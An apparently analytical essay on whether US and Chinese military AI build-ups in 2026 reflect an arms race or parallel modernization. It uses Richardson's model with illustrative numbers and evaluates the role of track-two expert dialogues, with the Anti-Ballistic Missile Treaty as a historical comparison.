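A military's purchases are better evidence of its beliefs than the alarmed articles its officers publish in its journals, because purchases cost far more money. But purchases are still poor evidence of its reasons for buying. China and the United States both brought more AI into their forces in 2026, and they would have done so whether they were reacting to each other or modernizing for their own reasons as commercial AI improved.

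### Telling a race from parallel modernization

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, worked out the standard model of an arms race between the two world wars. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two states. Each year, the first state's arms change by

*ky* − *ax* + *g*.

The term *ky* is the state's reaction to the arms it thinks its rival has. The term *ax* is the burden of the arms it already owns, which slows further building. The constant *g* is pressure to build that is unrelated to the rival's arms, such as a modernization plan or a defence industry looking for orders. The second state has an equation of the same form, with its own *k*, *a* and *g*.

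If *k* is zero on both sides, the two states are modernizing in parallel, and each stops at *g*/*a* whatever the other does. If *k* is above zero on both sides, they are in a race, which may settle or escalate without limit. Suppose one state adds a unit of arms for some outside reason. Its rival eventually adds *k*/*a* units in reply, and the first state responds to that increase in the same way. The first state's response equals the original unit multiplied by the product of the two *k*'s and divided by the product of the two *a*'s. If the product of the *k*'s is larger than the product of the *a*'s, each round is bigger than the last and the race escalates without limit. If it is smaller, the rounds shrink and the race settles.

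The table takes *a* = 0.4 and *g* = 1 on both sides, so the product of the *a*'s is 0.16.

| Case | *k* of each state | Product of the *k*'s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel modernization | 0 and 0 | 0 | Both settle at 2.5 |
| Mild reactions | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | Both settle at 10 |
| Mild reactions, but one state overestimates its rival by half | 0.45 and 0.3 | 0.135 | They settle at 34 and 28 |
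| Mild reactions, but both overestimate by half | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.2025 | The race runs away |
| Strong reactions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | The race runs away |

Perception affects the race through *k*. A government reacts to the arms it believes the other side has, so overestimating them by half has the same effect as raising *k* by half. A loss of trust, as in the earlier game, would also raise *k*, because the same arms would seem to require a larger response. In this example, both arsenals roughly triple if one state overestimates by half, and the race goes from stable to runaway if both do.

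The numbers are invented, and military software is much harder to add up than the defence budgets Richardson worked with. But the model shows why a build-up after the Iran war would be hard to interpret. The war could have raised China's *g* instead of its *k*, since planners who saw the Maven Smart System work might want a Chinese version whoever they expected to fight. If China's *g* rises from 1 to 1.5 in the mild-reaction case, China settles at about 12.9 and the United States at about 12.1. Both build more, although neither has changed its opinion of the other.

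The learning view predicts a rise of this kind, while the spiral view predicts a higher *k*. Telling them apart from the totals alone would take many years of data, and the war began nine months ago. For now, the best available evidence is the dates of particular programmes and any reasons officials gave for them.

### What the PLA wanted before the war

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent baseline for Chinese thinking. The study, done for the American research organisation RAND, analysed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. The Chinese authors wanted AI at every step of the kill chain, faster communications, groups of AI agents that could work together, and data that flowed between land, sea, air and space forces. They also wanted AI to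 manage supplies, transport and repairs.

PLA Daily published one or two articles a month on AI in kill chains during this period. Much of what Chinese officers wrote about Maven in April 2026 therefore repeated a familiar argument with a new example.

The authors admitted to weaknesses, including scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who did not understand AI. They also worried about back doors in software and about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what fits his existing view. They paid little attention to the risk that AI could escalate a conflict or escape human control.

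An older study suggests that the Chinese warnings of 2026 about AI in a nuclear crisis were not a reaction to the Iran war. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, and looked most closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of the writers distrusted immature military AI. They feared that it could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese troops, and they complained about poor data, sensors and testing.

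Chinese experts were worried about escalation at least three years before the war. The apparent lull in 2024 and 2025 may have been real, if officers became more confident or censors stricter. It may also result from the choice of journals, since only 20 of Bresnick's 59 articles were by authors from the PLA or its academies, and many of the others came from defence companies and civilian universities.

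A military's requests to suppliers are more direct evidence of what it plans to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to combine satellite, drone and video data, to find and track targets in every domain, to assess bomb damage and to help commanders choose a plan. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for programs to predict political tension from news and social media.

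Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were more for experiments than for finished weapons. But the Chinese military also awarded contracts. Another CSET study drew on 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years.

The requests show both kinds of motive in Richardson's model. Many were for technology to find submarines or counter satellites, two areas in which the PLA thinks the United States has an advantage, and these are good evidence that China's *k* was above zero long before the Iran war. But some of the PLA's needs would exist without any American build-up. It wants decision-support software to make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers, and some requests were for portable systems to produce fake video in Tibet.

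Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, because many were too vague or served several purposes at once, so the 9,000 documents do not yield an estimate of *k*. The requests also end 14 months before the war, and the articles in the RAND study end seven months before it, so a change in the autumn of 2025 could be mistaken for a result of the war. The obvious remedy is to collect the PLA's requests from 2026 and compare them with the older ones, but outsiders would have trouble checking the comparison because the older requests are no longer online.

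### What was new in China in 2026

The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* describes the Air Target Agent System, which Chinese researchers published in April. When a user orders an analysis of activity at a port, for example, a language model divides the order into smaller tasks, such as detecting and classifying ships, and assigns each to a specialised program. In a test on a port, the system cut the analysis time from 342 seconds to 198 and raised the success rate from 70 to 90 percent. When one recognition model failed because other work was occupying the processors, the system automatically switched to another.

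The researchers almost certainly started work on the Chinese system before the first American strike in Iran on 28 February, because they had to design, build and test it, write up the results and get them through peer review. The system therefore probably did not begin as a reply to the American use of AI in Iran, although the article opens with that use, the system resembles part of Maven, and the journal that published the article belongs to a PLA university.

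Other new systems also appeared too early to be responses to the war. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a frigate, the Qinzhou, with an algorithm meant to cover blind spots in its air defences. An official military website announced it on 30 March, far too soon for the navy to have developed it in response. In a test in January, before the war, one soldier supervised about 200 drones. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Defense News he saw no reason why the PLA would not learn from American and Israeli AI in Iran and use something similar. His forecast may well be right, but it doesn't show that the PLA has already done so.

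Cheap air defence could be a harder case to judge. Graham's survey in Breaking Defense includes authors linked to the PLA's air force who concluded from Iran, Ukraine and Gaza that China should pair its advanced systems with cheaper sensors and interceptors. Before the Iran war, a 2025 study had modelled how Israel's Iron Dome would cope with dense rocket attacks, and Chinese companies had advertised anti-drone systems that combined missiles, guns and lasers. If the PLA buys large numbers of cheap interceptors in 2027, many people will credit the war, but the purchase alone would not show whether the war had made an existing idea a higher priority.

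The most authoritative statement of what China plans to build is its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (Marcrum, 2026) reports that officials began preliminary research in March 2024 and started drafting a year later. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the plan in October 2025. The government submitted a draft to the legislature on 5 March 2026, and the legislature adopted it at the end of its session on 12 March, according to *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P). The drafters therefore had five days to take account of the war before the submission, and another week before the vote.

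In Euclera's English translation, the final text of China's new five-year plan promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities". That sounds like a response to Maven, and Tang finds in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that unmanned and intelligent warfare had not appeared in earlier five-year plans under Xi Jinping.

Tang also compared the final defence chapters with the previous autumn's recommendations. He found that the late additions concern sharing resources between the military and the civilian economy, preparing industry for war and protecting service members, and he thinks they came more from local governments and companies than from senior officers. He attributes much of the rest to frustration at home, which is *g* in Richardson's model. The leadership repeats the same orders in plan after plan because earlier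 reforms did not achieve what it wanted.

The plan's account of the outside world did change. Marcrum points out that the final version describes a "marked increase in the uncertainty and instability of the external environment", which the October version does not. He thinks American actions probably had more to do with this than the border clashes between Pakistan and Afghanistan, and he lists the new US security and defence strategies, the January raid in Venezuela and the attack on Iran. This is the best evidence that American behaviour made the party's official outlook more pessimistic that winter, but none of it concerns AI. The attack on Iran was also the most recent of these events, so it had the least time to affect the wording.

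The change was also one of degree. The political scientist Minxin Pei (2025) wrote in November 2025 that the October recommendations already rested on more pessimistic assessments of the outside world and called for new investment in military capabilities. In CSET's translation, the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* describes multiplying "uncertainties and unpredictable factors" and growing threats from "hegemonism and power politics", a phrase Chinese officials often use about the United States. Marcrum found the most dramatic change in diplomacy, where the party moved the chapter on its own model of world order from near the end of the plan to chapter 24 and added a passage on the United Nations.

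China's defence budget shows no jump. Daily Catalyst's *The Most Technology-Obsessed Five-Year Plan in History* reports a 7 percent increase for 2026, after 7.2 percent in each of the previous three years. Officials would have settled the figure before the Iran war or in its first days. The official budget also understates what China spends and gives no total for AI. The budget due in March 2027 will be the first regular one that could reflect lessons from the war.

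China was reacting to American military power well before 2026, as the requests for submarine-hunting software show. No one has yet shown that it reacted to the Iran war with anything more than words. Liu reported that PLA Daily urged the military to adopt AI faster, which could influence later budgets. It is too early to conclude much from the lack of new programmes, because the PLA was slow to respond even to the Gulf War and does not publish its classified purchases.

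### How Americans read Chinese military AI

American officials have also had trouble judging what the other side can do. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds said China had built its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project to link sensors and weapons. He said that in the past year China had been adding AI to its network "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*).

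Rounds sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, so he may have seen secret evidence, but he gave no figures. He wanted to keep the peace that mutual nuclear deterrence has maintained. He feared that AI in such networks would let a war start much more quickly, and this concerned him more than Chinese intentions did.

In April, Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University had told Defense News that Chinese academic writing openly acknowledged that China could not yet close the overall gap in military AI. Yi and Rounds could both be right, since a country can catch up quickly and still be behind. But if Chinese planners react to the size of the gap and American planners react to how fast it is closing, both will see a reason to build more.

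Chinese companies gave the Americans a more concrete worry during the war. Asia Times, drawing on a Washington Post report, says that two of them, MizarVision and Jing'an Technology, used AI to combine satellite images with flight and shipping data and map American deployments in the Middle East. Neither company is formally part of China's military, although some companies of this kind hold PLA-linked certifications.

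US officials disagreed about how much to believe. Jing'an said it had tracked four B-2 stealth bombers, reconstructed their routes and intercepted their communications. Kharon, a research firm, thought the recordings had probably come from public aviation channels and the routes from earlier flight patterns. An American who believed Jing'an's advertising would have overestimated Chinese capability, much as a Chinese reader of the Western press could overestimate Maven.

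The evidence about satellites is stronger. InternetUA's *Китайський супутниковий ШІ навчали на чипах Nvidia* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on CNBC's reporting, describes leaked Iranian documents analysed by the Financial Times. Iran's Revolutionary Guard agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of a satellite in the network of the Chinese company Chang Guang. The satellite photographed bases in the region before and after strikes around March 2026 that damaged five American refuelling aircraft in Saudi Arabia. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran also obtained images from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three US servicemen. China's foreign ministry denies any link between the network and Iranian military operations.

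AI's role in this affair is much less certain. In July 2025, Chang Guang's researchers published a paper about CGEarthEye, a model that finds objects such as aircraft and ships in satellite images. They had trained it on 16 Nvidia chips. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (2026) quotes CNBC as reporting that the chips were used to train the AI of the satellite "that targeted" American bases. But according to InternetUA, the documents do not confirm that CGEarthEye processed the images Iran used in its strikes. Iranian analysts could have studied the images by eye. The deal also came 17 months before the war, so it cannot have been a Chinese response to American use of AI in Iran.

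American models may also be helping the PLA directly. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

In Richardson's model, this kind of borrowing works mainly through *a*, because it makes AI cheaper for China to build. If it cuts China's *a* from 0.4 to 0.2 while the American *a* stays at 0.4, the product of the two falls from 0.16 to 0.08, below the 0.09 that mild reactions produce. A race that would have settled now keeps escalating, although neither government has come to see the other as more threatening.

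### What Washington did about it

The American reaction to the satellite companies is the easiest to trace to a cause, because the State Department named the conduct it was punishing. On 8 May, it sanctioned MizarVision, Chang Guang and a third Chinese company, The Earth Eye. The department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* accuses MizarVision of publishing images that detailed US military activity during the war, and The Earth Eye of giving Iran satellite images. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that the department accused Chang Guang of collecting images of American and allied military facilities to meet Iranian requests.

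The sanctions were unlikely to have a real-world effect, according to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*, which noted that MizarVision had used images sold from Western satellites. Washington has more influence over Western suppliers. In late November, it asked private satellite companies to restrict images of the Middle East because it was concerned that Iran could use them to target American troops, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported. That request was about Iran more than China. Both measures were attempts to deny an opponent something, so they are not evidence of an American build-up.

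Chinese AI is harder to connect to American military spending. Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy in January, seven weeks before the war, so it cannot have been prompted by Chinese tracking during the war or Chinese articles about the war. Ordinary adoption was also already moving fast. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon said in May that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its GenAI.mil platform within five months of its launch, so the platform also opened before the war.

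The Pentagon later requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, but American experience may explain the request better than fear of China does. A military that thinks its software has just worked well in war will want more of it, whatever its rivals are doing. No public evidence links the request to a particular Chinese system.

Export controls on advanced chips raise the same problem of timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in written testimony on 3 December that his company followed the rules. CNBC published its story about the Chinese satellite the same day, so the story did not prompt the hearing, though it could still affect what Congress does next. Washington had already tightened its controls in October 2023, and Nvidia stopped supplying the A800, the chip used to train CGEarthEye, that year.

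Probasco and colleagues recommended that the United States invest in hiding its forces from Chinese sensors, speed up its defence purchases and keep its chip controls. If the Pentagon adopts these measures and cites Chinese AI as the reason, that would be much better evidence that the United States is reacting to China than general talk of a race. American officials have talked this way for years, and it helps them win money for projects they might want anyway. The head of Booz Allen, a defence contractor that specialises in AI, similarly stressed AI's importance to long-range kill webs at the December forum.

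So far, American readings of Chinese AI have led to sanctions, but not to any identifiable increase in military spending. Rounds, who helps write defence legislation, made his remarks only in December. Any spending his alarm prompts would appear in later budgets, where it would be hard to separate from the growth the Pentagon had already planned.

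## What track-two dialogues carry between rivals

Most people who judge a rival's military AI rely on contracts, satellite images and journal articles. A few dozen Chinese and American experts have also been discussing the subject face to face since 2019. If Chinese observers misread the American use of AI in Iran, these meetings are one of the few places where an American could tell them so. The participants have said a fair amount about how they talk to each other, but there is no public evidence that they have discussed the Iran war.

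### Who takes part

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run the best-documented track-two series. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, started it in October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026. According to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), the teams met in third countries and kept to two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst.

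Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, explained its purpose at a webinar transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Around 2018, people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, but the two governments had little contact on the subject. He feared each would build up in response to the other without knowing its intentions. He also hoped any rules the two countries worked out would spread to others, as he thought nuclear rules had.

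Most participants are academics and former officials. Colin Kahl, who led the American team at the time of the webinar, had been the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden. CISS does commissioned research for China's foreign ministry and other ministries. Connections like these mean that somebody in government will probably read a participant's report, but they also make it harder for the participant to stray far from official policy.

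Other series overlap with this one. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Swiss mediation organisation, spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts on a draft code of conduct for military AI. The experts included people with backgrounds in intelligence, law and weapons design, according to HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. CISS and HD also held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, as CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) records.

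Track 1.5 talks include serving officials. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) describes an August 2026 meeting between the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, attended by about 40 officials, scholars and business people. AI was on the agenda alongside political trust and trade, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026), so the talks were much broader than those Brookings and CISS hold.

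### Learning what the other side's words mean

Retired general Jack Shanahan joined an unofficial US-China dialogue around 2020. He recalled in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently, and "we were talking past each other". The two sides understood the difference only after both had written down their definitions. DefenseScoop does not name the organiser, but this was probably HD's series, because the participants were working on a voluntary code of conduct.

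The United States and China define autonomous weapons differently, and missing the difference could have serious results. Suppose a drone chooses its own targets but its operator can call it off. The Pentagon's definition counts it as an autonomous weapon. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, China reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapon" for systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A Chinese promise never to use such weapons would permit the drone, and if China then used it, an American who didn't know about the difference might accuse China of breaking its word.

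Brookings and CISS set up a working group on terminology. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared six terms, including autonomy and lethality. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they set each government's published definitions side by side and did not look for a shared one. That April, Xiao and Zhu reported "consensus on 25 terms", though the two sides still differed on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The consensus can't have extended to the wording, because the two teams published separate glossaries. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), has since been expanded twice, and its compilers stress that none of its definitions is official.

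Some of the entries are demanding, such as the American definition of "meaningful human control", which requires people to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that an attack is lawful. It also requires proper training and a tested weapon. By this standard, the strike on the school at Minab may well have lacked meaningful human control even if a person made the final decision. Sun Chenghao of CISS warned more generally, in a written exchange between members of the two teams, that in many systems the human role often shrinks to "formal approval or symbolic oversight".

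In the early rounds, each team also circulated memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these had the most effect. If each side believes the other doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead, each has a reason to cut corners on safety too. The memos showed each team that the other did understand the dangers, which weakened one argument for hurrying.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the dialogue, said even simple scenarios got people away from their scripts. The Americans wrote some of the scenarios and the Chinese wrote others, so each side could see what the other feared most. At in-person meetings, Chinese and American experts played on the same team.

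One exercise in the series DefenseScoop describes began with a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" killing the other country's pilot because of a fault in its algorithm. The players soon realised nobody would believe this explanation. A former American official said the exercise was an eye-opener for the Chinese, who had preferred to discuss broad principles. The group later drafted standards for testing AI and investigating accidents.

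### The public silence about the Iran war

Xiao and Zhu explained that the Brookings and CISS teams invented scenarios because there were too few real cases of military AI. One scenario involved a large model that supports battlefield decisions. The Maven Smart System, which included Claude, did something close to this in Iran two years later. The experts had therefore discussed such a system before the war, and they now have a real case to examine.

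No public account by a participant describes a track-two session on Maven, the tempo of the American strikes or the school at Minab, so it is unknown whether the dialogues have examined them. None of the five essays that Xiao and colleagues published in June 2026 discusses the war. Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two American members, discussed the dialogue at length in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded in the fifth month after the war began. They talked about cyberattacks, biological weapons and the United Nations, but not about Iran.

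In September, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published a pair of papers in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises them. Sisson proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wanted a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of meaningful human control, and a military hotline for AI incidents. These proposals barely address software that finds targets for conventional bombing, which the United States had just used on a large scale.

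A senior Chinese official was more open the following week. AsiaOne reports that State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in a government outlet that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes on Iran.

The experts may have discussed the war in private. Meserole said the teams published nothing for the first few years because confidentiality helped people speak freely. But the one public example of how they handle questions about military practice is not encouraging. At the 2025 webinar, a journalist from Breaking Defense asked how the two countries' military uses of AI were alike and how they differed. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then explained that no one there could speak for either military, and said that the United States had published its policies while the Americans were still waiting for similar statements from China.

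The design of the games also steers the experts away from the question of American motives. Schneider took care that players could not tell from a scenario which country had caused the accident. This makes it easier to discuss a fault that neither side wanted, but it helps much less in deciding what a deliberate American campaign shows about American aims, since that question is about one country's conduct. Judging by the public evidence, the dialogue has addressed the danger of accidents but not the possible misreading of American motives.

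### How reports reach officials

Brookings and CISS invited official observers to their meetings and sent summary reports to their governments, according to Xiao and Zhu. The Americans at the May 2024 dialogue in Thailand, which DefenseScoop covered, met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to see them again afterwards. Much of the reporting is informal. The former official said people like him could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped the Chinese did the same.

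Spies also carry messages between rivals. The same official assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because he wanted Chinese officials to hear what he said, and an intelligence report would get it to them faster.

The reports have a more obvious recipient in Beijing than in Washington. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, while in the United States the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share that responsibility. But a Chinese official who reads a report may be unable to act on it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that no one in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the Americans in a crisis until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

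Participants in a dialogue can also change what they report to their governments. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the United States mainly wants security. Suppose also that experts from a state that mainly wants security make a reassuring impression at 80 percent of meetings, while experts from an aggressive state do so at 40 percent. An honest participant reports the impression he got, but a cautious one, afraid of looking naive, reports half of his reassuring impressions as alarming.

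| | Honest participant | Cautious participant, and the official knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after a reassuring report | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Trust after an alarming report | 0.44 | 0.64 |

A reassuring report is equally persuasive from either participant, because the cautious one never invents good news. An alarming report from the cautious participant should count for much less. An official who doesn't know about the caution will lower his trust to 0.44 when he should lower it only to 0.64. He will make this mistake often, because 60 percent of meetings with a peaceful United States would now produce alarming reports, instead of 20 percent.

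These figures are invented, but participants on both sides have reasons for caution. A Chinese scholar could damage his career by vouching for American intentions. Shanahan, who has faced a lot of criticism for taking part, stresses that he enters every meeting with his "eyes wide open".

### The official talks in Geneva

The two governments held an official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the same week as the unofficial one in Thailand. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry and Seth Center of the US State Department chaired it. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported that the foreign ministry had described the exchanges in those terms.

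Hass, by contrast, called the official dialogue "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the 2026 podcast, because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the result. He is a former official who now takes part in the unofficial talks, so the comparison favors the kind of talks he takes part in, but later events support him. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) noted that the meeting produced no agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command or autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Xiao pointed out that the governments had gone more than two years without another round.

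Comparing the official talks with the unofficial ones is partly unfair. Experts can spend a year on the word "autonomy" because nobody expects them to return with a deal. Officials have to deal with every other dispute between the two countries as well. RSIS (2024) warned a week after Geneva that the governments could not fully separate AI from the wider relationship. The unofficial talks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Xiao Qian said at the webinar that new American sanctions made each round harder.

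The failure in Geneva is also awkward for defenders of track two. Only weeks before, Brookings had written that track two's discretion was partly meant to prepare for official talks. By then the experts had been meeting for more than four years, had found several points of agreement and had learned how easily the two sides misunderstood each other's terms. The officials still could not agree on the purpose of their meeting. Either the people who planned the meeting did not receive the experts' lessons or they did not use them.

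The two leaders agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks. After their September summit, the White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

### The arguments about whether it works

Hass said he had met scepticism about track two both in government and since leaving it. Edelman, who has also worked in government, gave three answers. Governments can let outsiders explore an idea and then deny any connection with it. Officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. Outsiders may also have more creative ideas than officials. Edelman claimed only that the two countries have some interests in common, not that the participants trust each other's governments.

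At the webinar, Xiao Qian defended track-two dialogues by arguing that scholars should go ahead when governments are not ready to discuss a subject, so that the research exists when they are. As a precedent, she cited a glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

The most obvious objection to track-two dialogues is that the participants have no power. Edelman accepts this, and says that track two can never claim more access than official talks. Jiang (2026) gives the example of an earlier cybersecurity dialogue, where Chinese and American experts warned that a cyberattack could interfere with nuclear command systems and cause a dangerous misunderstanding. Nothing they said appeared in either government's policies. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September 2026 papers.

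Another complaint, with some justification, is that participants repeat official positions. Xiao's essay in the June collection blames Washington's talk of winning a race and describes China as open to dialogue, much as a Chinese diplomat would. The American glossary quotes heavily from Pentagon documents. Repeating a position wastes time when both sides already know it from published documents, but it can be useful if the other side had misunderstood it, as Shanahan's experience with definitions shows.

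Track-two dialogues also have too few engineers. The panelists at the 2025 webinar were mostly specialists in security, cyber policy and international relations. Private companies built most of the current models, as Edelman points out, so former diplomats may not know how these systems fail. China-US Focus has published an argument for using track-two and track 1.5 talks to bring in more scientists and companies. Engineers are also likely to find common ground more easily on some subjects. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue, said that talks on cyberspace had turned into mutual accusations because no one could verify who was following the norms, whereas AI safety was more technical and neither side wanted to lose control of its systems. HD has included weapons designers, which suggests that organisers can recruit technical people when they try.

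Participants have made two specific claims of influence. In one, a participant told DefenseScoop anonymously that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the leaders' November 2023 summit without years of track-two talks. This is plausible because officials are more willing to raise a complicated subject with a president once they are comfortable with it. But the only evidence is the word of someone who had worked hard on those talks.

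The second claim concerns the leaders' November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl said with pride that it endorsed a principle the two teams had already agreed on. But the United States had committed to human control in 2022, when Kahl was still at the Pentagon, and an American official publicly urged China to match the commitment in May 2024, as RSIS noted. The United States therefore did not need the dialogue to come up with the idea. The experts may have helped Chinese officials accept it, but there is not enough public evidence to separate their influence from that of ordinary diplomacy.

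### Scientists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best-documented case for track two comes from the 1960s, when American scientists argued with Soviet scientists about missile defence. Most Soviet officials thought shooting down incoming missiles was harmless and obviously right. The American scientists thought it was dangerous because if one side could stop most of the missiles its rival had left after a first strike, the rival would fear that it could not retaliate and would build more missiles to get through.

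Much of this argument took place at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both blocs first met in 1957. At a conference in India in early 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the American case against missile defences. The Soviet participants were unconvinced, and later that year a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, published an article in favour of such defences. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty organised a smaller Soviet-American study group, which continued the discussion. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument in June 1967, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put it to him in person. A year later Moscow agreed to negotiate, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites.

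The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives the scientists much of the credit. He uses Soviet memoirs, interviews and archives to argue that Soviet scientists who had heard the American case abroad took it to their own leaders. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) puts more weight on earlier events in the United States. In his account, a community of American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control and persuaded Washington to adopt it. The idea then spread to the Soviet Union through Pugwash and official contacts.

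There are other good explanations for Soviet willingness to limit missile defences. The system around Moscow was expensive and worked badly, so Soviet leaders lost little by giving up a larger one. The Soviet Union was also catching up with the United States in long-range missiles, which made it a better time to freeze the competition. And Soviet leaders may have feared an American defence system more than they valued their own. On 24 June 1968 the US Senate voted to keep funding an American system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that Moscow was ready for talks. Supporters of the deterrence model can reasonably argue that the American programme brought Moscow to negotiate after four years of conferences had failed to.

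Some Soviet scientists reached the same view without going to the meetings. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was not part of Pugwash, wrote privately to the leadership in July 1967 to support an agreement limiting missile defences.

The explanations are compatible. Fear of the American system gave Moscow a motive to negotiate, but Soviet leaders also had to accept that limiting their own defences could make them safer, which Kosygin had denied a year earlier. The scientists had been making that argument since 1964. I think the scientists probably made the treaty easier to reach, but I doubt they would have succeeded without the pressure from the American programme and the problems with the Soviet one.

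The Soviet participants included senior members of the Academy of Sciences whom their leaders already consulted on weapons, so the complaint about engineers applies less to them than to today's dialogues. Satellites could also see a missile-defence site, but Kahl pointed out in the exchange with Xiao that an outsider can hardly tell a drone or satellite with AI from one without it, so an agreement on military AI would be much harder to check.

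Evangelista also argued that the centralised Soviet system made it hard for new ideas to reach the top, but easy to carry them out once the leaders accepted them. If China works similarly, most reports from track-two meetings will have no effect, but an occasional one may matter a great deal. This would fit what Hass calls the "jagged" progress of the talks.

### When talks correct a belief and when they spread alarm

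The American scientists had to show Moscow how a weapon would affect both sides, but they did not have to persuade anyone there that the United States was friendly. The AI dialogues have succeeded most clearly with beliefs of the same kind, such as what a word means or whether the other side knows how its systems can fail. An expert can put these things in writing, and the other side can judge them without trusting the expert.

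Dialogue could correct the misreading that proponents of the spiral view fear in a similar way. In the earlier trust game, the observer gave up on restraint if he thought few defensive states would use AI in war, and kept to it if he thought most would. Retired officers could move an observer from the first belief to the second by explaining how much staff work Maven saves and asking what the PLA would do with the same software. Chinese officers already know they want something like it, so they would not have to take an American's word about American motives. The conversation would not ease suspicions caused by the attack on Iran itself.

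Talks can also spread alarm by accident. In one session about acceptable error rates, a Chinese official said that a 75 percent safety level would do, and asked whether the other 25 percent meant "one dead American". The former American official who told DefenseScoop about it thought the remark might have been a joke. An accurate American report of the meeting would have had to include the remark, but without a description of the official's tone, it could have convinced the Pentagon that China was indifferent to accidents.

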